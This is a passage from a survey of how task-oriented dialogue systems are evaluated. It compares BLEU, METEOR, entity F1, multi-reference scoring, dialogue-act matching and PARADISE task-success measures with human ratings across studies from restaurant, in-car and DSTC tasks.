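The closest evidence comes from Liu and Lane (2017), who had people judge one system's replies in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking*. Their network keeps track of what the user wants, picks a sentence template and fills it in. On the same converted DSTC2 conversations as task 6, it matched 52.8% of the reference responses, but ten judges considered 73.6% of its replies appropriate. In some of the mismatches, the system ran the right search immediately, while the recorded assistant first asked whether the user wanted the south of town.

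If the judged replies were typical of the test set, at least 20.8% of all replies were appropriate but did not match. These replies make up 44% of the mismatches, or more if the judges rejected any of the matching replies. This means at most 72% of the appropriate replies matched.

Human ratings of one system cannot show whether accuracy ranks systems correctly. Liu and Lane list the gated memory network at 48.7%, four points below their own model, but nobody rated its replies. If 65% of its appropriate replies matched the reference, compared with 72% for Liu and Lane's model, then 75% of its replies would have been appropriate, making it the slightly better system. The paper also does not report how many replies the ten judges read or how often they agreed.

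Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020) measured the correlation between selection accuracy and human ratings for conversation without a task in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*. They trained ten systems on film subtitles and had five people rate each system's replies to 56 dialogue histories. They then tested the same systems on 1,019 multiple-choice questions, each with one right reply and three wrong ones, and counted the reply to which a system assigned the highest probability as its choice.

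How closely accuracy matched the human ranking depended heavily on the wrong replies in the test. Test makers usually draw these at random, so some are very easy to reject and others, such as "I don't know", would be acceptable answers. Across 100 random versions of the test, accuracy had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ranking, with a range of 0.06 to 0.67. The team also built a version in which the wrong replies shared words with the right one and annotators had removed any that were acceptable. Accuracy on this version had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.09 for BLEU-2 and −0.36 for BLEU-1.

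With ten systems, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Sato and colleagues also warn that their test does not suit task-oriented dialogue systems. Still, the candidate sets in the restaurant tests resemble the random version more than the filtered one, because they hold thousands of utterances and nobody removed those that would have been equally good replies.

People also find it hard to pick out the recorded reply. Deriu and colleagues describe research in which human judges chose the same utterance for a given context only about half the time. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (Lowe, Serban and colleagues, 2016) reports that people asked to identify the real next utterance did much better than chance on three data sets, and that experts did better than novices. The recorded reply is therefore far from arbitrary, so a system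 that often finds it has probably understood something, although a competent person would also be marked wrong on some replies.

### Twitter and Ubuntu

For the experiment that most researchers cite against word-overlap metrics, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with a computer operating system. None of the conversations involved bookings. Each had five possible next replies: one written by a person, one generated by a neural network, two existing utterances retrieved by programs, and one random utterance from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies per data set from 1 to 5 for how sensible they were in context. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

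On Twitter, BLEU-2 correlated best with the human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. When the researchers split the judges at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both data sets, so the judges had a fairly stable idea of a good reply, which the metrics did not measure well.

Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" from the replies lowered BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 correlated nearly as well as BLEU-2, although only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth. Smoothing gave the other replies tiny scores based on their single words and word pairs, so BLEU-4 was in effect a noisier version of BLEU-2. Length also affected the metrics more than it affected human ratings. Replies whose length differed from the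 reference by more than about six words had an average BLEU-1 of 0.10, against 0.17 for the rest, but their average human rating was almost the same (2.57, against 2.66 for the rest).

The paper also warns about statistical significance. On the full Ubuntu test set, one embedding metric scored a neural retrieval model at 0.650 and two simpler models at 0.571 and 0.536, each with a margin of error of 0.003. A developer could reasonably take this for a clear win, even though the same metric's correlation with the judges was −0.14 on the 100 rated replies. A large test set makes the scores more precise but doesn't ensure that the metric measures the right thing.

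The sample of rated replies was small. The 95% confidence interval for BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 runs from about 0.17 to 0.52, and the true uncertainty is greater because the replies come from only 20 conversations. For BLEU-4's correlation of 0.12 on Ubuntu, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.31, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The 25 judges also had similar backgrounds.

Mehri and colleagues trace the current interest in dialogue metrics to the paper by Liu and colleagues. That paper is indirect evidence about booking systems, though. Its Ubuntu users do have a problem to solve, but neither of its data sets has slots to fill or a database to search, and an enormous range of replies can make sense. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when a system only has to put a given dialogue act into words, and they called for someone to test this.

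### Putting a dialogue act into words

*Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (Sharma, El Asri and colleagues, 2017) compares human ratings with metric scores on two restaurant data sets. DSTC2 has one reference sentence per input, produced from an automated assistant's templates. Restaurants has two per input, written by people. Each input is a set of dialogue acts, such as an instruction to inform the user that the food is Chinese. The researchers picked 20 inputs from each data set and collected five sentences for each input: a reference and the outputs of four generators. Eighteen people rated how appropriate each sentence was for the specified acts, and the researchers kept the 11 raters whose ratings agreed most.

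This task is easier to score because someone has already decided what the sentence should convey. In a full dialogue, a system matches the transcript only if it picks the recorded act and also the recorded wording:

$$P(\text{match}) = P(\text{same act}) \times P(\text{same wording} \mid \text{same act})$$

If both probabilities are one half, a system matches 25% of the time when it must choose the act and 50% of the time when the test supplies it. On DSTC2, a program that picked a random training sentence with the right acts and slots scored 0.81 on BLEU-4, far higher than systems that choose their own acts score on MultiWOZ.

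The judges are also asked a different question. In the Australian restaurant example, people who read the whole conversation may well approve of the reply asking about the part of town, but people who must decide whether it expresses "confirm: Australian" would have to mark it down, as the metric does. Agreement between judges and metric therefore rises, even though the metric is no better at recognising a sensible reply.

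The table combines the results of the two studies. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation with the average human rating, then the Pearson correlation in brackets.

| | Twitter | Ubuntu | DSTC2 | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 (0.39) | 0.04 (0.06) | −0.32 (0.53) | 0.09 (0.17) |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 (0.14) | 0.12 (0.11) | −0.32 (0.46) | 0.11 (0.26) |
| METEOR | 0.19 (0.19) | 0.06 (0.14) | 0.30 (0.58) | 0.35 (0.49) |
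| ROUGE-L | 0.12 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.29 (0.45) | 0.35 (0.38) |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.30 (0.57) | 0.45 (0.33) |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 (0.18) | 0.09 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.62) | 0.45 (0.29) |
| Two halves of the judges, Spearman | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the metrics agree with people better in task-oriented dialogue. The table supports this for METEOR, ROUGE-L and the embedding metrics. For BLEU, the result depends on which correlation coefficient is used, because BLEU-2 had a lower Spearman correlation with human judgments on both restaurant data sets than on Twitter. The researchers recommend METEOR over BLEU.

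A metric can have a positive Pearson correlation and a negative Spearman correlation with human ratings of the same sentences if nearly all the sentences are good. Suppose that six sentences have metric scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.10, and ratings of 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 1.0. The metric ranks the five good sentences in reverse order but scores the bad one lowest. Pearson's coefficient is 0.95, because the bad sentence is so far from the others, and Spearman's is −0.14. The real data were similarly skewed, with most sentences receiving the top rating of 5. BLEU may have given low scores to a few bad sentences and been useless for the rest.

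The design probably also made the metrics agree more closely with the judges. One of every five rated sentences was the reference itself, which automatically gets a perfect score and which judges will usually like. In the Twitter and Ubuntu experiment, judges rated a new human-written reply rather than the reference.

The bottom row of the table shows how well the judges agreed, but it compares the averages of two groups, which is a harder standard than a metric needs to meet, since averaging cancels out individual quirks. A fairer comparison is with one additional judge. If two groups of $k$ judges have averages that correlate at $R$, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation $r$ between two individuals, and from that follows the correlation between one judge and the average of $n$ others:

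$$r=\frac{R}{k-(k-1)R}\qquad\qquad r_{1,n}=\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}$$

These estimates are rough because they assume that all judges are equally reliable. For Twitter, one judge would correlate with the others at about 0.78, more than twice BLEU-2's figure. The estimate is 0.63 for DSTC2 and 0.45 for Restaurants. Greedy matching and vector extrema also reach 0.45 on Restaurants, so the best metrics there were about as good as an additional judge. This is mostly because the judges disagreed about which of many acceptable sentences deserved a 5.

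### Two references or five

Only BLEU's Spearman correlation was negative on DSTC2, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that having a single reference is the cause. On Restaurants, which has two references, BLEU's coefficient was slightly positive, and METEOR's was 0.35, compared with 0.30 on DSTC2. But the Pearson correlations were lower on Restaurants, and the data sets also differ in who wrote the sentences. The researchers did not score the same sentences with one reference and then with two, so the cause remains uncertain.

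A larger study found the opposite pattern. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 metrics on 2,460 sentences from three generators, which turned lists of facts about restaurants and hotels into text. The metrics did best on the data set with two references per input and worse on the two that averaged more than five. The researchers suggest this may be because, with many references of uneven quality, almost any sentence resembles one of them. Some references had grammatical errors, such as "does not allow childs", and a system that repeats these errors scores higher.

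Three crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 on whether it conveyed all the useful information, whether a native speaker could have produced it, and its overall quality. No metric reached even a moderate correlation with any of these ratings. The highest correlation for a word-based metric was 0.30, between BLEU-1 and informativeness for one generator on one data set. Counting words did slightly better there, at 0.33. When given two sentences for the same input, most metrics were not significantly better than random numbers at picking the one people preferred.

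One example, which is close to the booking conversation, involves a hotel called the Donatello that has internet access. The reference was "the donatello has internet", and a generator wrote that there is a hotel with internet access called the Donatello. People gave the generated sentence the top rating of 6, while the word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4.

The metrics were more useful for finding failures. Their correlations with human ratings were between 0.3 and 0.5 for sentences that people considered uninformative, but at most 0.2 for average and good ones. Since no more than 7% of the sentences had low ratings, the failures had little effect on the overall correlation. A developer could still use a low score as a reason to look at a sentence, but could not use the scores to choose between two decent ones.

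Novikova and colleagues also report that the metrics are reliable at the system level. They base this on only three comparisons, one per data set, each between two generators. Word-overlap scores were higher for the generator with the higher informativeness rating in all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. They were also higher for the generator with the lower overall quality rating in two of the three, though the differences in quality were small.

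### Twelve finalists in a competition

Competitions give better evidence about system-level agreement because people rate many systems on the same replies. *Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2021) describes one based partly on MultiWOZ. Users sometimes asked questions the database couldn't answer, such as whether a hotel accepts pets. A system had to notice such a question, find the right entry among thousands of frequently asked questions, and write a reply. Three crowd workers rated each reply from the 12 best of 24 teams for appropriateness and for accuracy.

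How often a system put the right entry first had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking. BLEU-1, which compared the final reply with the recorded one, had a correlation of 0.65. The choice of entry is also scored by exact match, but each question has only one right entry, so exact match is as fair here as it is for the bank's login check.

Both correlations are probably too high. The organisers multiplied both the automatic scores and the human ratings by how well each system detected the relevant questions, so a system that missed many of them scored badly on both. With only 12 systems, the confidence intervals are also wide, roughly 0.57 to 0.96 for finding the entry and 0.12 to 0.89 for BLEU-1.

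A year later the competition moved to spoken conversations with speech-recognition errors, and BLEU-1 stopped tracking human ratings. *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* (Thulke, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) compares the finalists of both years. The numbers are Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Score | Appropriateness, written year | Accuracy, written year | Appropriateness, spoken year | Accuracy, spoken year |
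|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right entry found | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| BLEU-1 against the recorded reply | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| METEOR against the recorded reply | 0.37 | 0.73 | −0.43 | −0.14 |

The first year's dialogues were mostly written, with a small spoken portion. In the second year, the systems had learned mainly from written dialogue, but the reference responses came from speech. Judges may have liked a clear, correct reply in written style even if it shared few words with the spoken reference. Thulke and colleagues had better results in the spoken year with scores for how faithful a reply was to the entry it was based on, which correlated with the ratings at 0.57 to 0.90. But in the written year, the same scores correlated with appropriateness at no more than 0.33. A metric that tracks human ratings for one set of systems can therefore fail to do so for another, even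 when the task is nearly the same.

### Live users and isolated replies

Eric and colleagues justified using BLEU to evaluate their in-car assistants by citing the stronger correlations that Sharma and colleagues had found for task-oriented dialogue. The human ratings from the in-car study are a good test of that choice because people rated the same three systems in two ways.

The systems were a rule-based program, a version of Eric and Manning's copy-augmented model called Copy Net, and the team's own key-value network, which learns to look up facts in a database. Copy Net cannot consult the database. In the first evaluation, crowd workers played the driver in live chats covering 120 scenarios, such as finding the nearest petrol station while avoiding heavy traffic. Each scenario was tried with all three systems and with another crowd worker as the assistant. Afterwards, the driver rated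 the assistant from 1 to 5. In the second evaluation, workers read and rated the systems' replies to 80 recorded dialogues.

| | Rule-based | Copy Net | Key-value network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 6.6 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Entity F1 | 43.8 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| Live: fluent | 3.20 | 2.33 | 3.36 | 3.98 |
| Live: cooperative | 3.39 | 2.42 | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| Live: humanlike | 2.87 | 2.02 | 3.09 | 4.04 |
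| Isolated replies: correct | 3.96 | 3.52 | 3.70 | – |
| Isolated replies: appropriate | 3.57 | 3.63 | 3.64 | – |
| Isolated replies: humanlike | 3.28 | 3.56 | 3.50 | – |

The key-value network and people have nearly the same BLEU score, but live users rated the network half a point lower on cooperativeness and almost a full point lower on humanlikeness. Copy Net's BLEU score is well above the rule-based program's, yet live users rated Copy Net 0.85 to 0.97 points lower on every question. The rule-based program had a low BLEU score because it had few sentence templates, but it could still find the right appointment, and its users seem to have cared more about that.

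Entity F1 ranks the four assistants in the same order as the live users did on all three questions. A random order of four assistants would match one time in 24. The result is encouraging but fragile, because the live ratings of the rule-based program and the key-value network differ by only 0.04 on cooperativeness. BLEU reverses only one neighbouring pair, so its Spearman correlation with the live ranking is still 0.8. That coefficient alone doesn't show how misleading BLEU's score for Copy Net is.

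Entity F1 also varies by task, which the overall figure does not show. For calendar appointments, the key-value network scored 62.9, close to the 64.3 that people scored. For finding places on a map, the network scored 41.3 and people scored 55.2. Copy Net had the best score of any system on weather questions, 50.1, but scored only about 28 on the other two tasks. The paper does not break down the live ratings by task, so readers cannot check whether users liked Copy Net better for weather questions.

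Readers of isolated replies disagreed with the live users, and their own ranking of the systems changed with the question. They rated the rule-based program the most correct, the key-value network the most appropriate by a small margin, and Copy Net the most humanlike. Their appropriateness ranking matches BLEU's, although only 0.07 points separate first from last. Someone who validated BLEU against appropriateness alone would have concluded that it works.

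Human judges rated Copy Net's humanlikeness 3.56 on isolated replies and 2.02 in live chats. Different workers gave the two sets of ratings, so the exact drop means little, but the other two systems' ratings fell by only about 0.4. Eric and colleagues consider the live ratings more meaningful, because the isolated replies follow histories taken from their own data set, while real drivers type things that the systems have not seen. The supplied history probably also helped Copy Net because the human assistant in it may already have mentioned, for example, the time of an appointment, which Copy Net can then copy. In a live chat, Copy Net has to supply the time itself and cannot look it up.

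The live users rated the assistant's manner, and the study did not record how many of them got what they wanted. Those ratings and users' success are likely related. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), annotators' ratings of whole dialogues correlated more strongly with goal completion than with any other attribute (Spearman correlation of 0.86).

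### Replies from language models

The systems in these experiments predate today's large language models, and there is little comparable evidence on newer ones. In 2024, Saley and colleagues found that judges preferred GPT-4's replies to those of a trained system with a higher BLEU score, but the comparison covered only two systems and two judges. Comparing human ratings with reference metrics for replies from 2025 and 2026 models, on a task such as booking, would be more useful than testing the older generators again.

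Metrics may correlate less with human ratings for newer models. In the study by Novikova and colleagues, the metrics worked best on bad sentences, including one that consisted of "but i" repeated. Current language models seldom write anything like that. If most of their replies are fluent and on topic, most comparisons will be between decent replies, where the correlations were 0.2 or less. Wrong phone numbers and bookings for the wrong party size still occur, and an entity score might catch those, but the evidence that entity F1 follows live ratings comes from four assistants in 2017.

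Exact matching is still in use. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) compares a new method for choosing an assistant's next short utterance with Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model that picks from the same candidates. A choice counts as correct if its text is identical to the recorded reply. The new method scored higher than the language model over 14,446 test events. However, some of the utterances are backchannels, brief signals such as "uh-huh" that show a listener is paying attention, and several of these will often work equally well. Part of the language model's lower score may therefore come from picking a different but equally good utterance. Human judges could settle this by rating the mismatches.

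## Accepting more than one correct reply

Judges approve of many replies that do not match the transcript, so researchers have tried comparisons that accept more replies. They have given systems several attempts, compared each reply with several references, and compared dialogue acts instead of words.

### Ten attempts instead of one

The top-ten rule that Bordes and colleagues applied to the concierge chats gives a system ten attempts at each reply. The candidate set held 11,482 utterances, so ten random guesses would include the right one less than 0.1% of the time. The memory network scored highest, at 16.7%, but a much simpler program reached 13.4% by finding the most similar user message in the training data and copying the reply to it. Even under the top-ten rule, the network got every reply right in only 1.2% of dialogues, or about five of the 402 in the test set.

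A top-ten cutoff may be too strict. Suppose the recorded reply is one of 40 candidates that promise to check something, and a system correctly ranks these 40 above all the others but in random order. The recorded reply will be in the top ten only a quarter of the time.

The rule can also be too generous. A system that ranks "goodbye" first and "i'll check" tenth gets the same credit as one that ranks "i'll check" first, although the user sees only the first choice. And the rule needs a ranked list, so it can't be applied to a system that writes a single reply.

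### Slots in any order

The designers of a simulation know which replies are valid and can accept all of them. Rajendran and colleagues did this in permuted-bAbI, a version of task 5 in which the assistant may ask for the missing slots in any order. It must still suggest higher-rated restaurants first, but it can offer equally rated ones in any order. A reply counts as correct if it matches any reply that is valid at that point. The invented system that scored 52% against an assistant that asked its questions in random order would score 100% under this rule.

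Writing out every permutation produced around 11,000 dialogues in each of the training, validation and test sets. The team drew 1,000 at random from each to match the size of the original task. The table shows results for a memory network with match features.

| Data | What the network learns from | Per-response accuracy | Per-dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task 5 | The recorded reply | 98.8% | 81.5% |
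| Permuted, about 11,000 dialogues | The recorded reply | 96.9% | 63.9% |
| Permuted, 1,000 dialogues | The recorded reply | 93.3% | 30.3% |
| Permuted, 1,000 dialogues | All valid replies | 92.5% | 26.4% |
| Permuted, 1,000 dialogues | The masking method | 95.2% | 47.3% |

The fall from 81.5% to 30.3% shows how hard it is to learn from transcripts that show one choice at a time, since learning one valid reply makes the network less likely to give another. It doesn't measure the penalty for scoring against a single reference, because the scoring already accepted every valid reply. To measure that penalty, researchers would have to score the same replies twice, once against the recorded reply and once against all the valid ones. Rajendran and colleagues report only the second score.

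Per-dialogue accuracy also magnifies the change. The network's error rate rose from about one in 83 replies to about one in 15. With 18 outputs per dialogue, the $p^T$ estimate gives per-dialogue accuracies of 80% and 29% for those rates, close to the reported figures.

Training on the full permuted set recovers about two-thirds of the loss, which suggests that the loss came mostly from training on too few of the possible orders. But more data might also have raised the score on the original task.

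Giving the network every valid reply during training did not help, and Rajendran and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot use this information. Their comparison also changed the network's output layer, from one that divides probability among the candidates to one that scores each candidate separately, which may partly explain the result. Another possible cause is that the permuted conversations contain more varied histories, which a list of valid replies does not simplify.

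The masking method tries to stop one valid reply from overwriting another. The network summarises the dialogue history as a list of numbers $s$. From $s$ and the recorded reply $a$, it computes a mask $m$ of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two lists position by position:

$$m=\sigma(W_s s+W_a a+b)\qquad\qquad s'=m\odot s$$

Here $W_s$, $W_a$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps each value to between 0 and 1. The network predicts the reply from $s'$, so each training example mainly changes the parts of the network that its mask lets through. In a second phase, which uses reinforcement learning, the network computes the mask without seeing the recorded reply and is rewarded for any valid reply. Some of the improvement to 47.3% may therefore come from that reward rather than the mask. Reinforcement learning alone, without match features, got no dialogue entirely right.

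On test dialogues with unfamiliar restaurants, all of these methods had a per-dialogue accuracy of 1% or less on both the original and the permuted task.

### The limits of a list

Permuted-bAbI works because each turn has few valid replies and a program can list them. With $n$ missing slots, there are $n$ acceptable questions at that turn, which is easy to check. But the whole conversation can follow $n!$ orders: 24 for four slots and 3,628,800 for ten. Collecting transcripts of every order, whether for training or as complete reference conversations, soon becomes impractical. Rajendran and colleagues sampled 1,000 dialogues, and one reason they give is that real data would not cover every permutation either.

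Differences in wording make the list even longer. If each question has $w$ possible wordings, there are $n!\,w^n$ valid sequences, which is more than 11 million for six slots with five wordings each. Human operators aren't limited to five, since they can phrase a question in ways that nobody has written down. A system that asked for the location and price range in one sentence would save the user a turn, but the rule cannot credit it because the simulator's assistant never does this.

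### Several human references

Without a simulator, researchers can ask people for alternative replies. A simple calculation shows where this should help. If operators give a reply with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently collected references matches it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In the earlier example of three possible questions, suppose the test has five references and ignores wording. A system then has a 97% chance of a match if it asks about the price range, 83% for the area and 67% for the party size. If the test instead requires exact wording, and an operator would use the system's sentence only 1% of the time, the chance is 5%. Extra references therefore help when there are only a few questions to choose from, but they help little when the wording can vary freely, unless the metric also gives partial credit.

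Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, measured the benefit with such metrics. They used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and paid crowd workers to write four more replies at each of 6,740 points. Other workers rated 92% of a sample of the new replies as appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. A system's reply $\hat{y}$ then received its score against the closest reference:

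$$\text{score}(\hat{y},R)=\max_{y\in R} d(\hat{y},y)$$

where $R$ is the set of references and $d$ is any metric, such as BLEU or METEOR. To test the scores, crowd workers rated 500 replies, five for each of 100 dialogue histories. The table gives the Spearman correlations with those ratings.

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
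| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Every metric improved with the new references, and one example shows why. A diner asks for the check, and a system replies that it will grab it and be right back. Judges gave this reply a 5, but its BLEU-2 score is 0.03 against the original reference, "ok, how was everything?". With new references that include "i'll get it right away", the score rises to 0.33.

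The correlations are still weak. BLEU-2 with five references correlated less with human judgments here than BLEU-2 with one reference did on Twitter in the study by Liu and colleagues, so the choice of conversations can matter more than the number of references. Collecting many more references would not solve the problem, because the correlation rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Extra references also raise the scores of dull replies, since a bland sentence has more chances to resemble one of them.

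The improvement was clearer in comparisons between systems. With one reference, replies from three of the four models had a higher BLEU-2 than human replies. With several references, human replies scored 0.16 and the best model's replies scored 0.11. One model still scored slightly higher than people on the two embedding metrics in the comparison.

These conversations involve no database and no booking, and the task-oriented comparison by Sharma and colleagues does not isolate the effect of extra references.

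### Weighting the references

BLEU treats all its references as equally good, but some replies are merely acceptable and others are excellent. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, had people rate the references and built the ratings into the score. Each reference $y$ gets a weight $w_y$ between −1 and 1, and the n-gram precision becomes

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_i\sum_g \max_{y\in R_i:\,g\in y}\, w_y\min\left(c(g,\hat{y}_i),\,c(g,y)\right)}{\sum_i\sum_g \max_{y\in R_i}\, w_y\,c(g,\hat{y}_i)}$$

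An n-gram gets the weight of the best reference that contains it, so it lowers the score if it occurs only in bad ones. If all the weights are 1, the score is ordinary BLEU.

Suppose judges had weighted the question about the part of town at 0.9 and the confirmation of the Australian restaurant at 0.6. A system that asks the question would have a single-word precision of 1. A system that confirms the restaurant would get 0.9 for "you", which is in both references, and 0.6 for each of its other seven words. Its precision would be $5.1/7.2$, or 0.71. Both replies would score well, and the one the judges rated higher would score higher.

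Galley and colleagues took extra references for Twitter conversations from similar exchanges in a collection of 29 million. They retrieved 15 candidates for each of 2,114 test messages, and five people rated each candidate in its new context. This required more than 150,000 ratings before testing any system. In one set, "they were very disappointed!!!" got a weight of 0.6 and a remark about the weather in Russia got −0.7.

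The team then compared pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies and correlated the difference in score with the difference in human ratings. BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with one reference and 0.34 with the well-rated references. Adding the poorly rated references lowered it to 0.32, because systems scored higher on BLEU for resembling them. DeltaBLEU reached 0.48 with the full set. These figures cannot be compared with those of Gupta and colleagues, because averaging over 100 replies removes much of the noise in individual scores.

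The metric still counts matching words, so it gives no credit to a good reply that resembles none of the references. Borrowing references from similar conversations would also be riskier for bookings, because a borrowed reply may name the wrong restaurant. The metric would subtract points for a wrong phone number only if that number appeared in a badly rated reference.

### Comparing dialogue acts

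Comparing dialogue acts ignores wording, so any way of asking for the party size matches any other. The test needs an agreed set of acts and a label for every reply. Some systems choose an act before writing the sentence, so their replies already have labels. For a language model that only writes text, a person or another program has to label the replies and may make mistakes.

The number of good replies still marked wrong depends on how detailed the labels are. Zhang and colleagues' system for dialogues with several appropriate replies uses labels such as "[hotel] inform name" and "[hotel] inform name price". If the recorded assistant gave only a hotel's name and the system adds the price, the labels don't match exactly and the reply is marked wrong. Scoring the items separately gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. "[hotel] recommend name" would also fail an exact comparison,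 although a user may not care whether the assistant mentions a hotel or recommends it. With coarser labels, all three replies would match, but if the labels don't record which hotel was named, a reply naming the wrong hotel matches too.

The question about the part of town still fails because its act differs from the recorded one. Scoring against several references could fix this, and references are easier to find when replies are compared by act. Four slots can be known or missing in only $2^4=16$ combinations, so a tester could accept any act that a recorded assistant performed with the same slots missing. Some of those acts would be wrong in context, such as asking about the area when the user has just said she doesn't mind.

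### References written by language models

A language model can write extra references for much less than crowd workers charge. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, used a language model to rephrase existing references and found that metrics then agreed better with human judgments. Rephrased references would give credit for "the phone number for" where the transcript has "the phone number of", but not for a question about the area where the transcript has a confirmation. In *RevisEval* (2024), a language model instead corrects the system's reply, and the corrected version becomes the reference. A sensible question would need little correction and should score well. A wrong phone number would lose points only if the model could look up the right one.

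*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested newly written references on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two replies to the same prompt. BLEU with five references from language models picked the users' preferred reply 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two models trained on human preferences and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply. Which model wrote the references mattered more than how many there were. BLEU scored over 72% with one reference from a strong model and 60.9% with one from a very small model.

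References also helped LLM judges in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Giving 11 judges a reference written by GPT-4o raised their average agreement with people from 73.7% to 79.1%. Voting over several references added less than one more percentage point. Both studies used general instructions, so they do not show how well generated references work for bookings, where writing a reference would require the database as well as the conversation.

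Listing the possible answers is more practical when they are limited. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) uses a language model to list acceptable places to pause in a spoken sentence. The method keeps only the answers the model gives in more than a tenth of its attempts and accepts a match with any of them.

### When people do the matching

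Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen argue in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) that tasks leave less room for different replies than open-ended questions do. GPT-4o wrote two replies at each of 100 points in their task-focused conversations and judged that 93% of the pairs had similar content. For open-ended questions, the figure was 74%. But these figures measure how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, whereas a system tested on a transcript has to match someone else's replies.

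The human ratings are more informative. Professional writers composed conversations on topics such as customer service and trip planning, and various language models then wrote the next turn. Five people judged how closely each reply's content matched the writer's and, separately, whether the reply was reasonable. In one conversation about a faulty printer, the model gave fuller instructions than the writer and added a question. One annotator gave the reply 3 out of 5 for matching content but judged it reasonable.

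Content scores varied widely between models, but reasonableness scores were nearly the same. When Subasic and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on some of the writers' other conversations, its content and style scores rose by about 40%, with little change in reasonableness. They take the lack of variation in reasonableness as a sign that judging without a reference misses important differences. Alternatively, most of the replies may have been fine, and the model may have learned from training to reply as these particular writers would.

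## Scoring whether the user's task was done

An evaluator can check the result of a conversation, such as whether the user has a table for four at a cheap Italian restaurant, rather than compare the assistant's replies with a list of acceptable ones, however long. The order of the questions and the wording of the replies then affect the score only if they change the result.

### PARADISE

This idea is older than BLEU. In their 1997 paper *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues objected that scoring against reference answers favours one way of conducting a conversation. They proposed a formula that predicts users' satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs, such as the effort of correcting misunderstandings.

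Their running example compares two spoken services for train times. Agent A checks each detail with a yes-or-no question. Agent B includes what it has understood in its next question, such as "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?", and relies on the user to object if a city is wrong. In the sample conversations, finding a train takes 23 utterances with A and 10 with B, counting both speakers. Both conversations end with the same departure city, arrival city, part of the day and train time, so both count as fully successful.

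To measure success over many conversations, the researchers compare these final values with the ones in each user's instructions and compute kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In their invented data, 79.5% of the values are right with A and 59% with B, and chance would produce 7.9%. Kappa is therefore 0.78 for A and 0.56 for B. If $c_i$ are the costs, then

$$\text{performance}=\alpha\,N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)\qquad\qquad N(x)=\frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma_x}$$

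$N$ puts every measure on the same scale by converting it to the number of standard deviations above its average. An evaluator asks users to rate their satisfaction, then uses linear regression to find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict those ratings. The formula can then estimate satisfaction without a new survey.

For a smaller invented sample of 16 users, the regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repair utterances, which are those spent correcting a misunderstanding. It leaves out the total number of utterances because that rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. A's success is 0.24 standard deviations above the sample average, which adds 0.10 to its score, and its repairs are 0.69 standard deviations above average, which subtracts 0.54. A scores −0.44 and B scores 0.44. A gets the task right more often but scores lower because these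 users disliked repairs more than they valued success.

Other users might weigh the two differently, and Walker and colleagues warn against applying one system's formula to another. Deriu and colleagues describe later trials on real systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules. Formulas fitted elsewhere predicted satisfaction much better for the train system than for the dialling system, and they could not distinguish between groups of users. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a comparison for newer methods.

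### Inform rate and success rate

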